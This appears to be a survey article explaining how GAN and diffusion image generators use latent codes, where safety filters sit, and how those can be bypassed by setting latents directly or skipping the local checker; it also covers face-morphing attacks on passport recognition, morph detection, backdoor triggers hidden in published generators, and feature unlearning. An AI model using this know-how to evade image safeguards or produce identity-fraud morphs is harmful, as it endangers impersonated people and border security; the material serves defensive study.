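# Latent-space manipulation of GANs and diffusion models to produce harmful images

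## How image generators use latent codes, and where safeguards sit

An image generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The latent space is the set of all possible codes. Nearby codes usually give similar pictures, so a small, well-chosen change to the numbers can add a smile to a portrait or change the light in a street scene from noon to dusk. Most users never see these numbers. They type a description, called a prompt, and the software picks the starting numbers at random. Many safeguards work by checking the prompt, so they do not cover changes that someone makes to the picture by setting the numbers directly.

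The harmful images of concern are sexual images of real people, child sexual abuse imagery, graphic violence, and impersonation, meaning a convincing image of someone doing what they never did. Developers name much the same harms. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which covers a generator whose weights anyone can download, lists as misuse the impersonation of people without their consent, sexual content shown to people who have not agreed to see it, and "egregious violence and gore". OpenAI, which runs its generator as a hosted service, warns in its September 2026 *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* that greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, including sexual and political images of real people.

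### GANs and the spaces Z, W and W+

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator learns to tell real photographs from generated images, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real photographs. After training, the generator alone makes each image in a single pass, from a $z$ drawn from a simple distribution, typically a bell curve. The space of these codes is $Z$.

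Much later research builds on StyleGAN, a face generator from the chip company NVIDIA that adds a second space, $W$. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) describes a small eight-layer network that turns the 512 numbers of $z$ into another 512 numbers, the code $w$. The layers that draw the picture use $w$ in place of $z$, and $W$ is the space of these codes.

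Codes pass through $W$ because $Z$ is awkward to edit in. Suppose the training photographs include women with short and long hair but only short-haired men. Codes drawn from $Z$ follow a fixed distribution, and every region of it has to yield a plausible face, so training bends the map from codes to features to leave out long-haired men. Moving in a straight line through $Z$ to lengthen the hair may then change the sex of the face as well. Codes in $W$ need not follow any fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending. Karras and colleagues argued that training should favour this, and supported the argument with two new measures of how cleanly a latent space separates features. Their design did better than a traditional generator on both.

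Inside StyleGAN, $w$ acts on 18 layers, two at each resolution from 4 × 4 up to 1024 × 1024. Each layer rescales its features to a standard range, then gives each feature a new strength and offset computed from $w$. The next layer overrides these settings with its own, so the code fed to any one layer mainly affects certain aspects of the image. Karras and colleagues showed this by copying part of one face's code into another's. Copying the code for the coarse layers carried over pose, face shape and eyeglasses. The middle layers carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the fine layers carried over mostly the colour scheme.

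An editor can give each of the 18 layers a different $w$. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) did this, using 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers in all, and called the enlarged space $W^+$. Ordinary sampling never reaches most of $W^+$ because the mapping network supplies one $w$ for the whole image.

### Diffusion models: from noise to picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Developers train it by doing the reverse: they take a clean image $x_0$, mix in a known amount of noise $\epsilon$, and have the network predict the noise. In the notation of Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, the noisy version at step $t$ is

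$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from 1, where the image is clean, towards 0, where only noise remains. To generate an image, the software samples pure noise $x_T$, called the seed latent, and works back to $x_0$.

Early diffusion models added a little fresh noise at every step on the way back, so that one seed latent could lead to very different images. They were also slow. On the same graphics processor, making 50,000 tiny images took about 20 hours with such a model and less than a minute with a GAN. Song and colleagues introduced a sampler, DDIM, that can skip steps and adds no fresh noise. Each step starts from the network's prediction of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta$, and uses it to estimate the clean image:

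$$\hat x_0 = \big(x_t - \epsilon_\theta\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\big)\big/\sqrt{\alpha_t}.$$

The sampler then adds back a smaller amount of the same predicted noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \hat x_0\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}} + \epsilon_\theta\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}.$$

Suppose a single number has a clean value of 1 and noise of 0.5. At $\alpha_t = 0.36$ the noisy value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. If the network predicts the noise exactly, the estimate $\hat x_0$ equals 1, and the step to $\alpha_{t-1} = 0.64$ gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If the network instead predicts 0.25, the estimate of the clean value becomes 1.33 and the next noisy value 1.22. Changing the predicted noise therefore changes the image being produced, and this can be done at every step.

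DDIM adds no randomness after the seed latent is drawn, so the seed latent determines the image once the model, prompt and sampler settings are fixed. Song and colleagues found that images from the same seed latent shared most of their high-level features whether the sampler took 20 steps or 1,000. The seed latent therefore has much the same role in a diffusion model as $z$ has in a GAN.

Running all this on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an encoder that compresses an image and a decoder that restores it, then ran diffusion on the compressed version. Stable Diffusion v1.4 works this way. A 512 × 512 colour image holds 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers. The encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and outputs four channels, leaving 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers,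 which is 48 times fewer. The seed latent is the same size. Denoising turns it into a clean latent, which the decoder turns into pixels.

The seed number that many programs display is an integer used to generate the seed latent. In Keras' programming tutorial *A walk through latent space with Stable Diffusion*, one integer produces a seed latent that is a 64 × 64 × 4 block of noise. Changing the integer produces a different random block, while someone with access to the block itself can change any of its entries by any amount.

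### How the prompt enters

A separate text encoder converts the prompt into a text embedding, a numerical form of the words. In Stable Diffusion v1, the embedding is a grid of 77 × 768 numbers, or 59,136 in all, which is more than the latent contains. The denoising network is a U-Net, which narrows its input to a small middle layer and then widens it again. During denoising, it mixes in the text at several depths through cross-attention. For each position in the latent image, the network computes how relevant each of the 77 text positions is, then adds a blend of the text information weighted by relevance.

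On its own this link is rather loose, and images can drift from the prompt. An earlier remedy used a separate image classifier to push each step towards the wanted content. It required a classifier trained on noisy images, and the push resembled an attack on the classifier, since a step could raise the classifier's score without improving the picture. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, did away with the classifier. They trained one network both with and without the conditioning information by dropping it at random; for Stable Diffusion v1.4, CompVis dropped the prompt 10% of the time. At each generation step the network then makes two predictions, and the sampler combines them. In the form that *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) uses,

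$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}}).$$

At $s = 1$ this is the prediction with the prompt. Above 1, the step goes past that prediction, further in the direction that leads from "without prompt" to "with prompt". Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight $w$, where $s = 1 + w$ (their $w$ is unrelated to StyleGAN's). Stronger guidance makes the images match the prompt better but also resemble one another more, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains. The term "guidance" now covers any change to the denoising steps that moves the image towards or away from a concept, and one class of safeguards is based on moving it away.

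Newer generators such as Black Forest Labs' FLUX keep the encoder, the decoder and the seed latent but replace the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which processes patches of the latent together with the text. They use flow matching, in which the noisy version of an image lies on a straight line between the clean latent and the noise, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$. The network learns to predict the direction along that line, $\epsilon - x_0$, instead of the noise alone. Generation follows the predicted direction back from noise to image, usually without fresh randomness, so the seed latent again determines the result. Safety methods built for U-Net models do not always carry over. The transformer has no narrow middle layer for a method to work on, and some versions of FLUX take the guidance strength as an input and make a single prediction per step,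 which leaves no separate "no prompt" prediction to subtract.

### Inversion: from picture to code

Generation runs from code to picture. Inversion runs the other way: given an image, it finds a latent code from which the generator reproduces it. Photo editing is the usual motive. A GAN can only edit pictures that it has a code for, so an editor who wants to add a smile to a real portrait must first find the portrait's code. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, put the task as a minimisation,

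$$z^* = \arg\min_{z}\; \ell(G(z), x),$$

where $x$ is the given image and $\ell$ measures how far the generated one differs from it. One can search for the code by adjusting it step by step, which is accurate but slow, or train an encoder to guess it in one go, which is fast but tends to lose details such as the exact identity of a face. Hybrid methods let an encoder guess and then refine the guess by search. The choice of space matters as well. A code in $W^+$ can copy the photograph more closely than a code in $W$, but edits to it tend to come out worse.

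Abdal and colleagues took a StyleGAN trained only on human faces and searched $W^+$ for codes that would reproduce 25 test images, including cats, dogs, paintings and cars. The results were recognisable for all these classes, though slightly worse than for faces. The codes lay far from that of the average face, at distances of about 31 for faces, 71 for cats and 83 for cars. Blending two images by averaging their codes worked well for faces but not for cars, and the intermediate images between different classes showed the outlines of human faces. The team conjectured that the early layers still produce a face and the later ones cover it.

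That test is small, but it is a reason to use the word "reachable" carefully. A successful inversion shows that some code reproduces the picture, but not much more. The generator may not have learned what the picture depicts, and may have no realistic chance of producing it from a random draw.

For diffusion models, the natural way to recover an image's seed latent is to run the DDIM steps backwards. Song and colleagues encoded 32 × 32 test images this way and regenerated them. The mean squared error, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.014 with 10 steps to 0.0001 with 1,000. Because the images were small and the model did not use prompts, these figures do not transfer to Stable Diffusion, but the principle does. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) compares existing inversion methods and proposes a new one.

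### Where the safeguards sit

Developers can intervene at five points between the training data and the finished picture.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it works on | Takes the latent code as input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | Before training | Training images and captions | No |
| Prompt filter | Before generation | The prompt or its text embedding | No |
| Edited weights | After training | The network itself | No, but it alters what the codes produce |
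| Guidance | During denoising | The predicted noise, or the text embedding | Yes, unless it works on the text embedding alone |
| Image check | After generation | The finished picture | No |

One safeguard is to filter the training data, since a model trained without harmful images should struggle to generate them. CompVis did not do this for the first Stable Diffusion. It warned that the training set "contains adult material" and that the model was unfit for products without further safety measures. The developers of version 2.1 retrained on filtered data. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) lists the drawbacks of this approach: high cost, possible loss of quality, and no assurance that all the harmful content is gone. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that retraining Stable Diffusion takes more than 150,000 processor-hours.

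A prompt filter takes far less computation. In the common design that *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes, the filter converts the prompt into an embedding, compares it with the embeddings of a list of unsafe prompts, and discards the prompt if its embedding is too close to any of them. An innocuous prompt passes even if someone has altered the seed latent that goes with it, because the filter doesn't check the latent.

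Concept erasure edits a model's weights to remove a concept, so it applies to every later use of the model, whatever the prompt. *When Safety Collides* (2026) notes that it can also damage images unrelated to the concept. Guidance leaves the weights unchanged and steers each generation away from unwanted content. The same paper contrasts two guidance methods. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) changes the direction of the denoising steps in latent space, whereas SAFREE removes unsafe meaning from the text embedding. Of the two, only SLD acts on the latent as the image forms.

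A check of the finished image has no access to the latent code either, but this matters less than it does for a prompt filter, because a harmful picture is visible in the pixels however it was made. The check can still fail by misjudging the picture or by not running. Stable Diffusion's checker compares each output with a fixed list of concepts, each with a hand-set weight, according to *Stable Diffusion v1-4*, a copy of the model card published by the hosting company DeepInfra. In the model's public files, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the checker is separate from the U-Net, the text encoder and the decoder. On a private computer, whoever runs the model decides whether the checker runs too.

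A hosted service can enforce the checks. OpenAI's language model screens each request before it reaches the image generator, and a monitor then examines the input text and images and the resulting picture. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to provoke violations. For the larger of its two ChatGPT Images 2.5 models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe picture that a user would have seen. The split varied greatly by subject. For sexual content, only 10.4% of the prompts led to a safe picture and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. The service therefore relies heavily on the checks around the generator in that category, although some blocks may have come before any picture existed, so we can't tell from these figures what the generator would have drawn without the checks.

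### Access and success rates

How much protection a safeguard gives depends on the user's level of access. With white-box access, which anyone has when a model's weights are open, a user can read and run the model's internals. They can set the seed latent, change the text embedding, intervene between denoising steps and calculate how each number affects the result. With black-box access, a user can only send inputs and see outputs. The boundary is not always sharp, because a service may also accept a seed number or a starting image, which lets users influence the latent without controlling it directly.

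Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a detector finds the withheld concept in the output. OpenAI's 1.09% is a figure of this general type. Such rates are hard to compare across papers because they depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a developer has removed churches from a model and a church still appears in one image out of ten. A tester who makes one image per prompt will report about 10%. Another tester makes ten images per prompt, from ten independent seed latents, and counts a success if any of them contains a church. The expected rate is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, for the same model. Detector errors also change the rate, raising it if the detector mistakes castles for churches and lowering it if the detector misses churches in watercolours.

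## Steering a GAN: directions, blended faces and planted triggers

Someone who chooses a GAN's latent code has considerable control over the image. They can shift the code for a face until the face smiles, or blend the codes for two people into a face that resembles both. Someone who supplies the generator can also tamper with it so that one secret code produces an image the generator should never output. Prompt filters can't prevent any of this because these GANs don't take prompts.

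### Moving a code along a direction

Many features of GAN images change fairly steadily along straight lines in latent space. To find such a line for smiles, a researcher has a classifier label a large batch of generated faces as smiling or not, then fits a flat boundary between the codes of the two groups. The direction at right angles to that boundary, called its normal and written $n$, is the shortest way from one group to the other. InterFaceGAN, a face-editing method from 2020, moves codes along it:

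$$z' = z + \alpha n .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. A toy generator whose codes have only two numbers might have a boundary for "smiling" that passes through the origin and has the normal $n = (0.6, 0.8)$. The length of $n$ is 1, so a code's smile score is $n \cdot z$, which is positive for smiling and negative for not smiling. The code $z = (0.5, -1)$ scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.5. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the new code is $(0.5 + 0.9,\; -1 + 1.2) = (1.4, 0.2)$, and its score is 0.84 + 0.16 = 1.0. The classifier labels the face as smiling once $\alpha$ passes 0.5.

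The same edit may also change other features. Suppose that apparent age in this toy generator depends only on the second number. The edit moved that number from −1 to 0.2, so it also aged the face. The usual remedy is to remove the part of $n$ that affects age, which leaves the direction $(1, 0)$. A step in this direction keeps the age fixed but raises the smile score by only 0.6 per unit of movement, so the same gain of 1.5 takes a move of 2.5 instead of 1.5. A real code has hundreds of numbers, which leaves more room to separate features, but the boundaries are often curved, and a straight line that works near the starting face can stop working farther away.

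Wang, Yu and Fritz (2020), in *Hijack-GAN*, dealt with the curvature and also examined how much access an editor needs. They took two face generators, StyleGAN and an older model called PGGAN, both trained only to produce random faces. They used only black-box access, with the latent code as the input. They trained a small network to predict, from the code alone, a classifier's output for the resulting face. Because they had full access to this network, they could use it to calculate which way to move the code. They recalculated the direction at every step, so the path could curve.

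Hijack-GAN changed smiles, age, eyeglasses and apparent sex, turned heads, and shifted the position of noses and mouth corners. Its bending path helped most on StyleGAN and on features that are rare in the training photographs, such as blond hair. InterFaceGAN's straight line tended to change a person's age when it added glasses. When both methods had to hold other features still, Hijack-GAN also did less damage to image quality. On a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, unedited StyleGAN faces scored 11.1, Hijack-GAN's edits 14.9 and InterFaceGAN's 21.5. For smiles, however, the straight line predicted the effect of each step more accurately than Hijack-GAN's stand-in network did, perhaps because the network's training set left out ambiguous faces.

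No method could make certain edits. The editors could turn a head sideways or up and down, but they could hardly tilt it towards a shoulder and could not move the eyes, because the training photographs were all aligned at the eyes. Features that occur together in the photographs also tended to change together. The direction for moving a mouth corner overlapped with the direction for smiling about eight times as much as with the direction for apparent sex.

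These limits affect which harms are plausible. A generator trained on portraits has no direction that leads to an image of a street fight. Impersonation is a more plausible danger, since inversion can supply a code for a real person's portrait, and moving the code along a direction can then change the person's expression, pose or apparent age without their consent. Wang and colleagues tested only innocuous features, but they concluded that a published GAN may be used for purposes its makers never intended, and urged owners to consider this before a full release.

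Their black-box setting still requires the user to choose the code, so a service that draws each code itself and returns only the picture would block the method. The method also needs a lot of data. The team used 200,000 labelled images for each facial attribute, and one customer requesting that many from a hosted generator would be conspicuous. Neither obstacle applies to someone with a downloaded copy. People can also choose codes so that the resulting images mislead deepfake detectors.

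### Blending two people into one face

A face morph is a picture that resembles two people closely enough for a face recognition system to accept it as either. The main worry is passports, because applicants in many countries supply their own photograph. One person could apply with a morph and another could later travel on the document. Blasingame and Liu (2023), in *Leveraging Diffusion For Strong and High Quality Face Morphing Attacks*, mention a reported case from 2018 in which a German activist obtained a passport with a photograph that combined his face with an Italian politician's.

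Morphing is older than GANs. Landmark-based software locates points such as the eyes, nose and mouth in two photographs, warps the photographs until the points coincide, and blends the pixels. The result often has double edges around the irises or hair. A GAN morph blends codes instead of pixels. Inversion finds a code for each person, and the generator produces a new face from a code between the two, usually without double edges.

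Researchers measure the threat with a face recognition system. The system converts each face into a list of numbers, called an identity embedding, and accepts two photographs as the same person when the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold. Studies commonly follow the EU border agency Frontex and set the threshold so that the system wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pairs of strangers. A morph succeeds only if both contributors match it, so its success depends on the weaker of the two matches.

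By this standard, early GAN morphs were much less dangerous than they looked. In *Can GAN Generated Morphs Threaten Face Recognition Systems*, Venkatesh, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made 2,500 morphs of each type from photographs of 140 people. A commercial recognition system accepted 98.91% of the landmark-based morphs as matches for both contributors, but only 41.49% of the StyleGAN ones. ArcFace, an open-source system, accepted 86.04% and 21.1%. Neither system accepted any morphs from MorGAN, an earlier GAN limited to 64 × 64 pixel images. The commercial system was more accurate in ordinary use but more vulnerable in this test. The team's explanation is that a system built to tolerate poor photographs also tolerates morphs.

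A face generated from the code halfway between two people's codes may not resemble both of them. The generator and the recognition system are both nonlinear, so the midpoint of the codes need not produce the midpoint of the identities. Suppose a code is one number and the recognition system's embedding of the resulting face is the square of that number. Two people with codes 1 and 3 have embeddings 1 and 9. The code halfway between them is 2, with an embedding of 4, which is 3 away from the first person and 5 away from the second. If the system accepts anything within 4.5, it accepts this face as the first person only. A face with an embedding of 5, midway between the two identities, would have passed as both. Marriott, Romdhani and colleagues (2020) identified this problem in *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks*. StyleGAN separates coarse features from fine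 ones, but nothing in its training makes identity change linearly with the code.

Venkatesh and colleagues suggested two further causes. The StyleGAN morphs matched the geometry of both faces less well than morphs made with landmark software, which copies that geometry directly. StyleGAN had also been trained on a different collection of photographs, so it tended to make every face look more like the ones in its training set.

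Marriott and colleagues found far lower success rates, below 3%, but under different conditions. They set the threshold at one wrong acceptance in 100,000 pairs of strangers, which is a hundred times stricter. They also used casual photographs of public figures and paired each person with the closest match among fifty random others. A determined pair of fraudsters might resemble each other more. But the team compared each morph with the same photographs used to make it, which favours the attacker.

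Their more useful result is that a better face recognition algorithm can accept more morphs. The 2019 algorithm they tested accepted 2.96% of the halfway morphs, against 1.99% for a weaker one from 2017. Because the newer algorithm was better at telling strangers apart, it could meet the one-in-100,000 target with a laxer threshold, which more morphs cleared. A stricter threshold cut its morph acceptance rate to 0.07% but raised the share of genuine users it turned away from 0.25% to 0.73%. An operator who sets thresholds by looking only at strangers and genuine users can therefore accept more morphs with every upgrade, and Marriott and colleagues recommend including morphs when choosing the threshold.

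### Diffusion morphs

Diffusion models have since removed much of the disadvantage. Blasingame and Liu used a diffusion autoencoder, which stores a picture as two codes, one for features such as the shape of the face and one for incidental detail such as how the hair lies. They compared its morphs with those from two GAN methods and two landmark methods, using three photograph collections and three recognition systems at the one-in-1,000 threshold. Across the nine combinations, a geometric mean of 19.8% of the diffusion morphs matched both people. The figure was 14.2% for the better GAN method, which corrects the blended code to preserve identity, 12.1% and 6.5% for the landmark methods, and 2.2% for plain StyleGAN2 blending.

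Success rates varied widely around those averages. The diffusion morphs succeeded 88.1% of the time with one collection of photographs and ArcFace, but 2.7% of the time with another collection and a recogniser called FaceNet. The choice of photographs and recogniser affected success more than the choice between the leading morphing methods.

By 2025, morphs had improved mainly in realism. *StableMorph* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) used Stable Diffusion to make morphs that showed the whole head and shoulders, as passport rules require, where many earlier methods gave only a tight crop of the face. These morphs fooled recognition systems about as well as older ones, slightly less well on one collection of photographs and more consistently across several systems on another, but their image quality was higher. On a standard quality score for face photographs, they averaged about 85 on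 both collections, while the genuine photographs averaged 57 and 62. Some online passport services automatically reject poor photographs, a check that used to catch some morphs by accident but would be unlikely to catch these.

The strongest recent results come from *Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026), which uses Arc2Face, a generator that takes a person's identity embedding as input much as Stable Diffusion takes a prompt. The method blends faces in this conditioning signal, so it works directly with the identity information that early GAN morphs lost. On photographs of 200 real people, 98.7% of its morphs fooled all three commercial recognition systems tested, compared with 95.9% for the best of seven landmark methods.

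The ranking changed on a second collection, of synthetic faces. Arc2Morph fooled at least one of the three systems 97.6% of the time, more than any rival, but it fooled all three only 63.6% of the time, against 74.0% for the best landmark method. The paper also reports near-perfect scores in a test with ten comparison photographs per person, but Arc2Face had generated both the photographs and the morphs, which made them unusually easy to match. Overall, the results suggest that Arc2Morph's morphs are comparable to landmark morphs and sometimes stronger, whereas the GAN morphs of 2020 fell far short of them.

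### Detecting morphs

Morph detectors come in two types. A single-image detector checks only the submitted photograph for traces of manipulation. A differential detector compares the submitted photograph with a trusted one, such as one taken live at a border gate. Passport offices often have to use single-image detectors because there may be no trusted photograph when someone applies.

Single-image detectors can score very well in laboratory tests. Venkatesh and colleagues found that StyleGAN morphs, despite their visual polish, were easier to detect than landmark-based ones. Four detectors had error rates between 0% and 0.68% on the StyleGAN morphs and between 1.57% and 15.42% on the landmark-based ones. However, the training and test images came from the same dataset, and detectors usually do well on the kind of morph they have already seen. Independent tests from that period gave much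 worse results. Marriott and colleagues cite a 2020 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which, with false alarms held to 1%, the lowest miss rate on four types of morph was 88%.

In NIST guidance for agencies that handle identity photographs, Ngan and Grother (2025) judge that some morph detectors are now accurate enough to be useful in operation. According to CADE's summary of the guidance, *NIST issues guidelines to detect fake face photos and prevent identity fraud*, single-image detection can be highly accurate when the detector was trained on morphs from the same software, but accuracy still drops sharply when it was not. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, a trade report on a 2026 NIST presentation, says that detectors keep improving while face recognition algorithms do not, which fits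 what Marriott and colleagues saw six years earlier.

Diffusion morphs can be easier to detect than morphs made with landmark tools. *FD-MAD* (2026), which introduces a detector based on an image's frequency content, reports error rates for two earlier detectors on several kinds of morph. Their error rates were 8.5% and 5.3% on morphs from a diffusion autoencoder, but about 18% for both on morphs from WebMorph, a landmark tool. The new detector's features placed the diffusion morphs in a tight group far from the genuine photographs, so the diffusion process evidently leaves a recognisable trace, at least in that family of morphs. These results don't show whether StableMorph or Arc2Morph images carry the same trace. *R-FLoRA* (Ramachandra, 2026) addresses unfamiliar morphs by combining measurements of fine image detail with a large, general-purpose vision model whose own weights stay fixed.

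With a trusted photograph to hand, a detector can turn morphing against itself. Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki (2026), in *Face Re-morphing*, blend the document photograph with the live one and check whether the blend resembles the live person more than the document did. The score is

$$\Delta s = \cos(L, R) - \cos(L, D),$$

where $D$, $L$ and $R$ are the identity embeddings of the document photograph, the live photograph and the new blend, and the cosine measures how closely two embeddings point the same way. If the document is genuine, all three embeddings belong to one person and the score stays near zero. If the document is a morph, it contains only part of the live person's identity, and blending in more of that person raises the similarity.

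In a two-number example, the live traveller's embedding is (1, 0), the other contributor's is (0, 1), and the morph is halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71). The morph's similarity to the traveller is 0.71. An equal blend of the morph and the traveller points along (1.71, 0.71), with a similarity of 0.92, so the score is about 0.22. Real embeddings do not average so neatly, but Jin and colleagues found a useful difference across several morphing methods and recognition models without training a detector. One blending tool they tried was the same kind of diffusion autoencoder that others had used to produce morphs.

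The simplest defence is to have a trusted party, such as the passport office, take the photograph, which removes the need for a detector. Ngan and Grother note that this reduces the threat considerably. The applicant has no opportunity to submit a blended face, whichever generator made it.

### A generator with a planted trigger

The attacks described so far misuse a generator that has not been tampered with, but a user may also download one that has. Training a large model takes a lot of computation. StyleGAN needed more than 41 days on a single high-end graphics processor, so many organisations would rather take a finished model from a public collection. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, studied how a malicious supplier could hide a backdoor in such a model. The generator produces ordinary pictures for ordinary codes, but produces a picture of the supplier's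 choosing when given one secret code, called the trigger.

Their demonstration on StyleGAN used a harmless target, a stop sign. The tampered model still generated realistic faces and produced the stop sign only when given the trigger. The tampering took less than a day on one graphics processor and added about 18% to the number of parameters. The team considered this increase substantial but not enough to arouse suspicion by itself.

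To measure how well the backdoor was hidden, the researchers fed the same 10,000 random codes to the original and tampered models and compared the faces. The value of each pixel differed by just over 2% on average, a change that few people would notice. A customer would also normally have no original model for comparison.

How much harm a backdoor can do depends on who controls the latent code. A supplier who can also feed codes to the deployed model, or predict its random numbers, can make the hidden picture appear at will. Otherwise the picture may never appear. Rawat and colleagues argue that the backdoor can do damage even then, because a company that learns its generator can produce an illegal image would probably have to shut it down, and would struggle to prove that no such image had entered the data or products derived from the generator.

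### Which inspections find a trigger

The obvious check for tampering is to generate many pictures and look at them, which is worth doing but mostly fails. In experiments with small generators of digits and everyday objects, the team drew a million samples from each tampered model and looked for the one closest to the hidden picture. For most of the attacks, that sample was no closer to the hidden picture than the best match from a clean model.

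Some leakage is expected because a neural network's output changes continuously with its input. Codes very near the trigger must therefore produce pictures that resemble the hidden one without quite matching it, and a random draw has some chance of hitting those codes. But the chance can be extremely small. Rawat and colleagues give the example of a hidden picture that leaks into every code whose numbers are all positive. Each number is positive half the time, so with 128 numbers the probability of drawing such a code is $2^{-128}$, or about 3 in $10^{39}$, and even a trillion samples would almost certainly miss it.

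A targeted search works better. The inspector picks a picture that might be hidden in the model and uses inversion to look for a latent code that reproduces it. On a digit generator that an attacker had retrained to hold a trigger, the search found an image at a squared distance of 0.002 from the hidden picture. On a clean generator, the closest image it found was at a distance of 821. But the inspector has to guess roughly what the hidden picture looks like.

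The search can also miss a trigger without any warning. When the attacker had added units to the digit generator instead of retraining the existing ones, the closest match was 816 away, practically the same as for a clean model. The search follows gradients, and the added units probably gave it almost no gradient to follow. The team made it work by aiming it at those units, but a real inspector would have to know which units they were. The same search did find the trigger in a smaller model of a different type, a variational autoencoder.

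An inspector checking a StyleGAN face model for a planted stop sign must also restrict the search to the codes in $Z$ that the generator draws from in normal use. A clean face model should not produce a stop sign from those codes. Abdal and colleagues found codes for cats and cars in the enlarged space $W^+$ of an untampered face generator, so finding a stop sign there would not prove tampering.

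Inspecting the model's structure and weights catches different kinds of tampering. The crudest backdoor adds a second generator to the first, with a switch that activates it at the trigger. Ordinary pictures are unchanged, so sampling will not reveal the backdoor, but anyone who can see the model's layout will notice it. This is the strongest argument for insisting on white-box access to a model from an unknown supplier. Added units can show up as large blocks of zeros in the weights, as they did in the small models. In StyleGAN the altered layer looked normal, and the team concluded that searching for the hidden picture was apparently the only way to find the backdoor.

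| How the attacker tampered with the model | Structure and weights | A million random samples | Search for a suspected picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached a second generator | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Mixed hidden pictures into the training data | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Trained from scratch with a hidden goal | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it, given a good guess |
| Retrained an existing generator | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it, given a good guess |
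| Added units to an existing generator | Finds it in small models, with expertise | Misses it | Unreliable |

An inspector who suspects a model but finds nothing can try to clean it. Rawat and colleagues suggest training the generator further on its own normal behaviour, which might make it lose its response to the trigger. They also tried pruning, which switches off the units that ordinary codes activate least. On the digit generators, pruning half the units in one layer spoiled the hidden picture in three of four attacks and left ordinary digits largely intact. In the fourth attack, which used an earlier team's method, the hidden picture survived. They call this result preliminary. Two other precautions take little effort by comparison. The user should control how the random codes are drawn and be wary of a supplier who prescribes an unusual distribution for them.

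Diffusion models can also have backdoors, with the trigger in the seed latent or, in a text-to-image model, in the prompt. Rawat and colleagues tested only GANs and variational autoencoders, so their detection results do not apply directly to diffusion models. Random sampling looks even less promising for a diffusion model, because each picture takes many denoising steps and a seed latent holds far more numbers than a StyleGAN code. A targeted search also takes more computation, since it has to trace the effect of each number through all of those steps.

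## Removing a feature or a person from a GAN

A direction in latent space that leads to smiles can also be used to identify the codes that produce them, and a developer can then adjust the trained generator to produce something else for those codes. A developer might do this because someone has asked for their face to be removed from a published model, or because the model produces images it should not. Retraining from scratch can take days and requires the original photographs, which the developer may no longer have. Researchers therefore modify the finished generator, which they call machine unlearning.

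### Retraining the codes for one feature

*Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs* (Moon, Cho and Kim, 2024) describes a method that needs only the generator and someone to sort its pictures. To remove eyeglasses, for example, a person picks out the faces with glasses from a few hundred generated ones. The software averages the codes of those faces and subtracts the average code of the other faces, which gives a vector that points towards glasses. Scaling this vector to length 1 gives the direction $e$, and the projection $p = e \cdot z$ measures how far a code $z$ lies along it. The software uses the average projections of the two groups to set a threshold $t$ between codes that probably give glasses and codes that probably don't.

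The team then makes a copy $g$ of the original generator $f$ and trains the copy on random codes. The picture that $g$ has to match depends on the projection:

$$g(z) \;\to\; \begin{cases} f(z) & \text{if } p < t,\\ f\big(z-(p-t)\,e\big) & \text{if } p \ge t.\end{cases}$$

For the code (3, 4), the direction (0, 1) and a threshold of 1, the projection is 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4, which exceeds the threshold by 3. The copy must therefore learn to output the image that the original generates for (3, 4 − 3) = (3, 1). A code such as (3, 0.5) falls below the threshold, so its image doesn't change. The first number, which might control hair colour, stays at 3, so the copy learns to generate much the same face without glasses. This training doesn't require photographs of the same person with and without glasses.

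Moon and colleagues retrained a StyleGAN to remove features from the faces it generates. The original model was trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs. After retraining, the share of random faces in which a classifier found glasses fell from 6.16% to 0.19%, and the share with beards fell from 21.96% to 1.37%. On the older PGGAN, fringes fell from 6.74% to 0.42%, close to the 0.49% from a comparison model trained on photographs without fringes. The retraining took about ten minutes on four graphics processors. Image quality dropped slightly, with the PGGAN's distance from real photographs rising from 48.1 to 49.8 on FID, the standard measure of distance between two sets of images.

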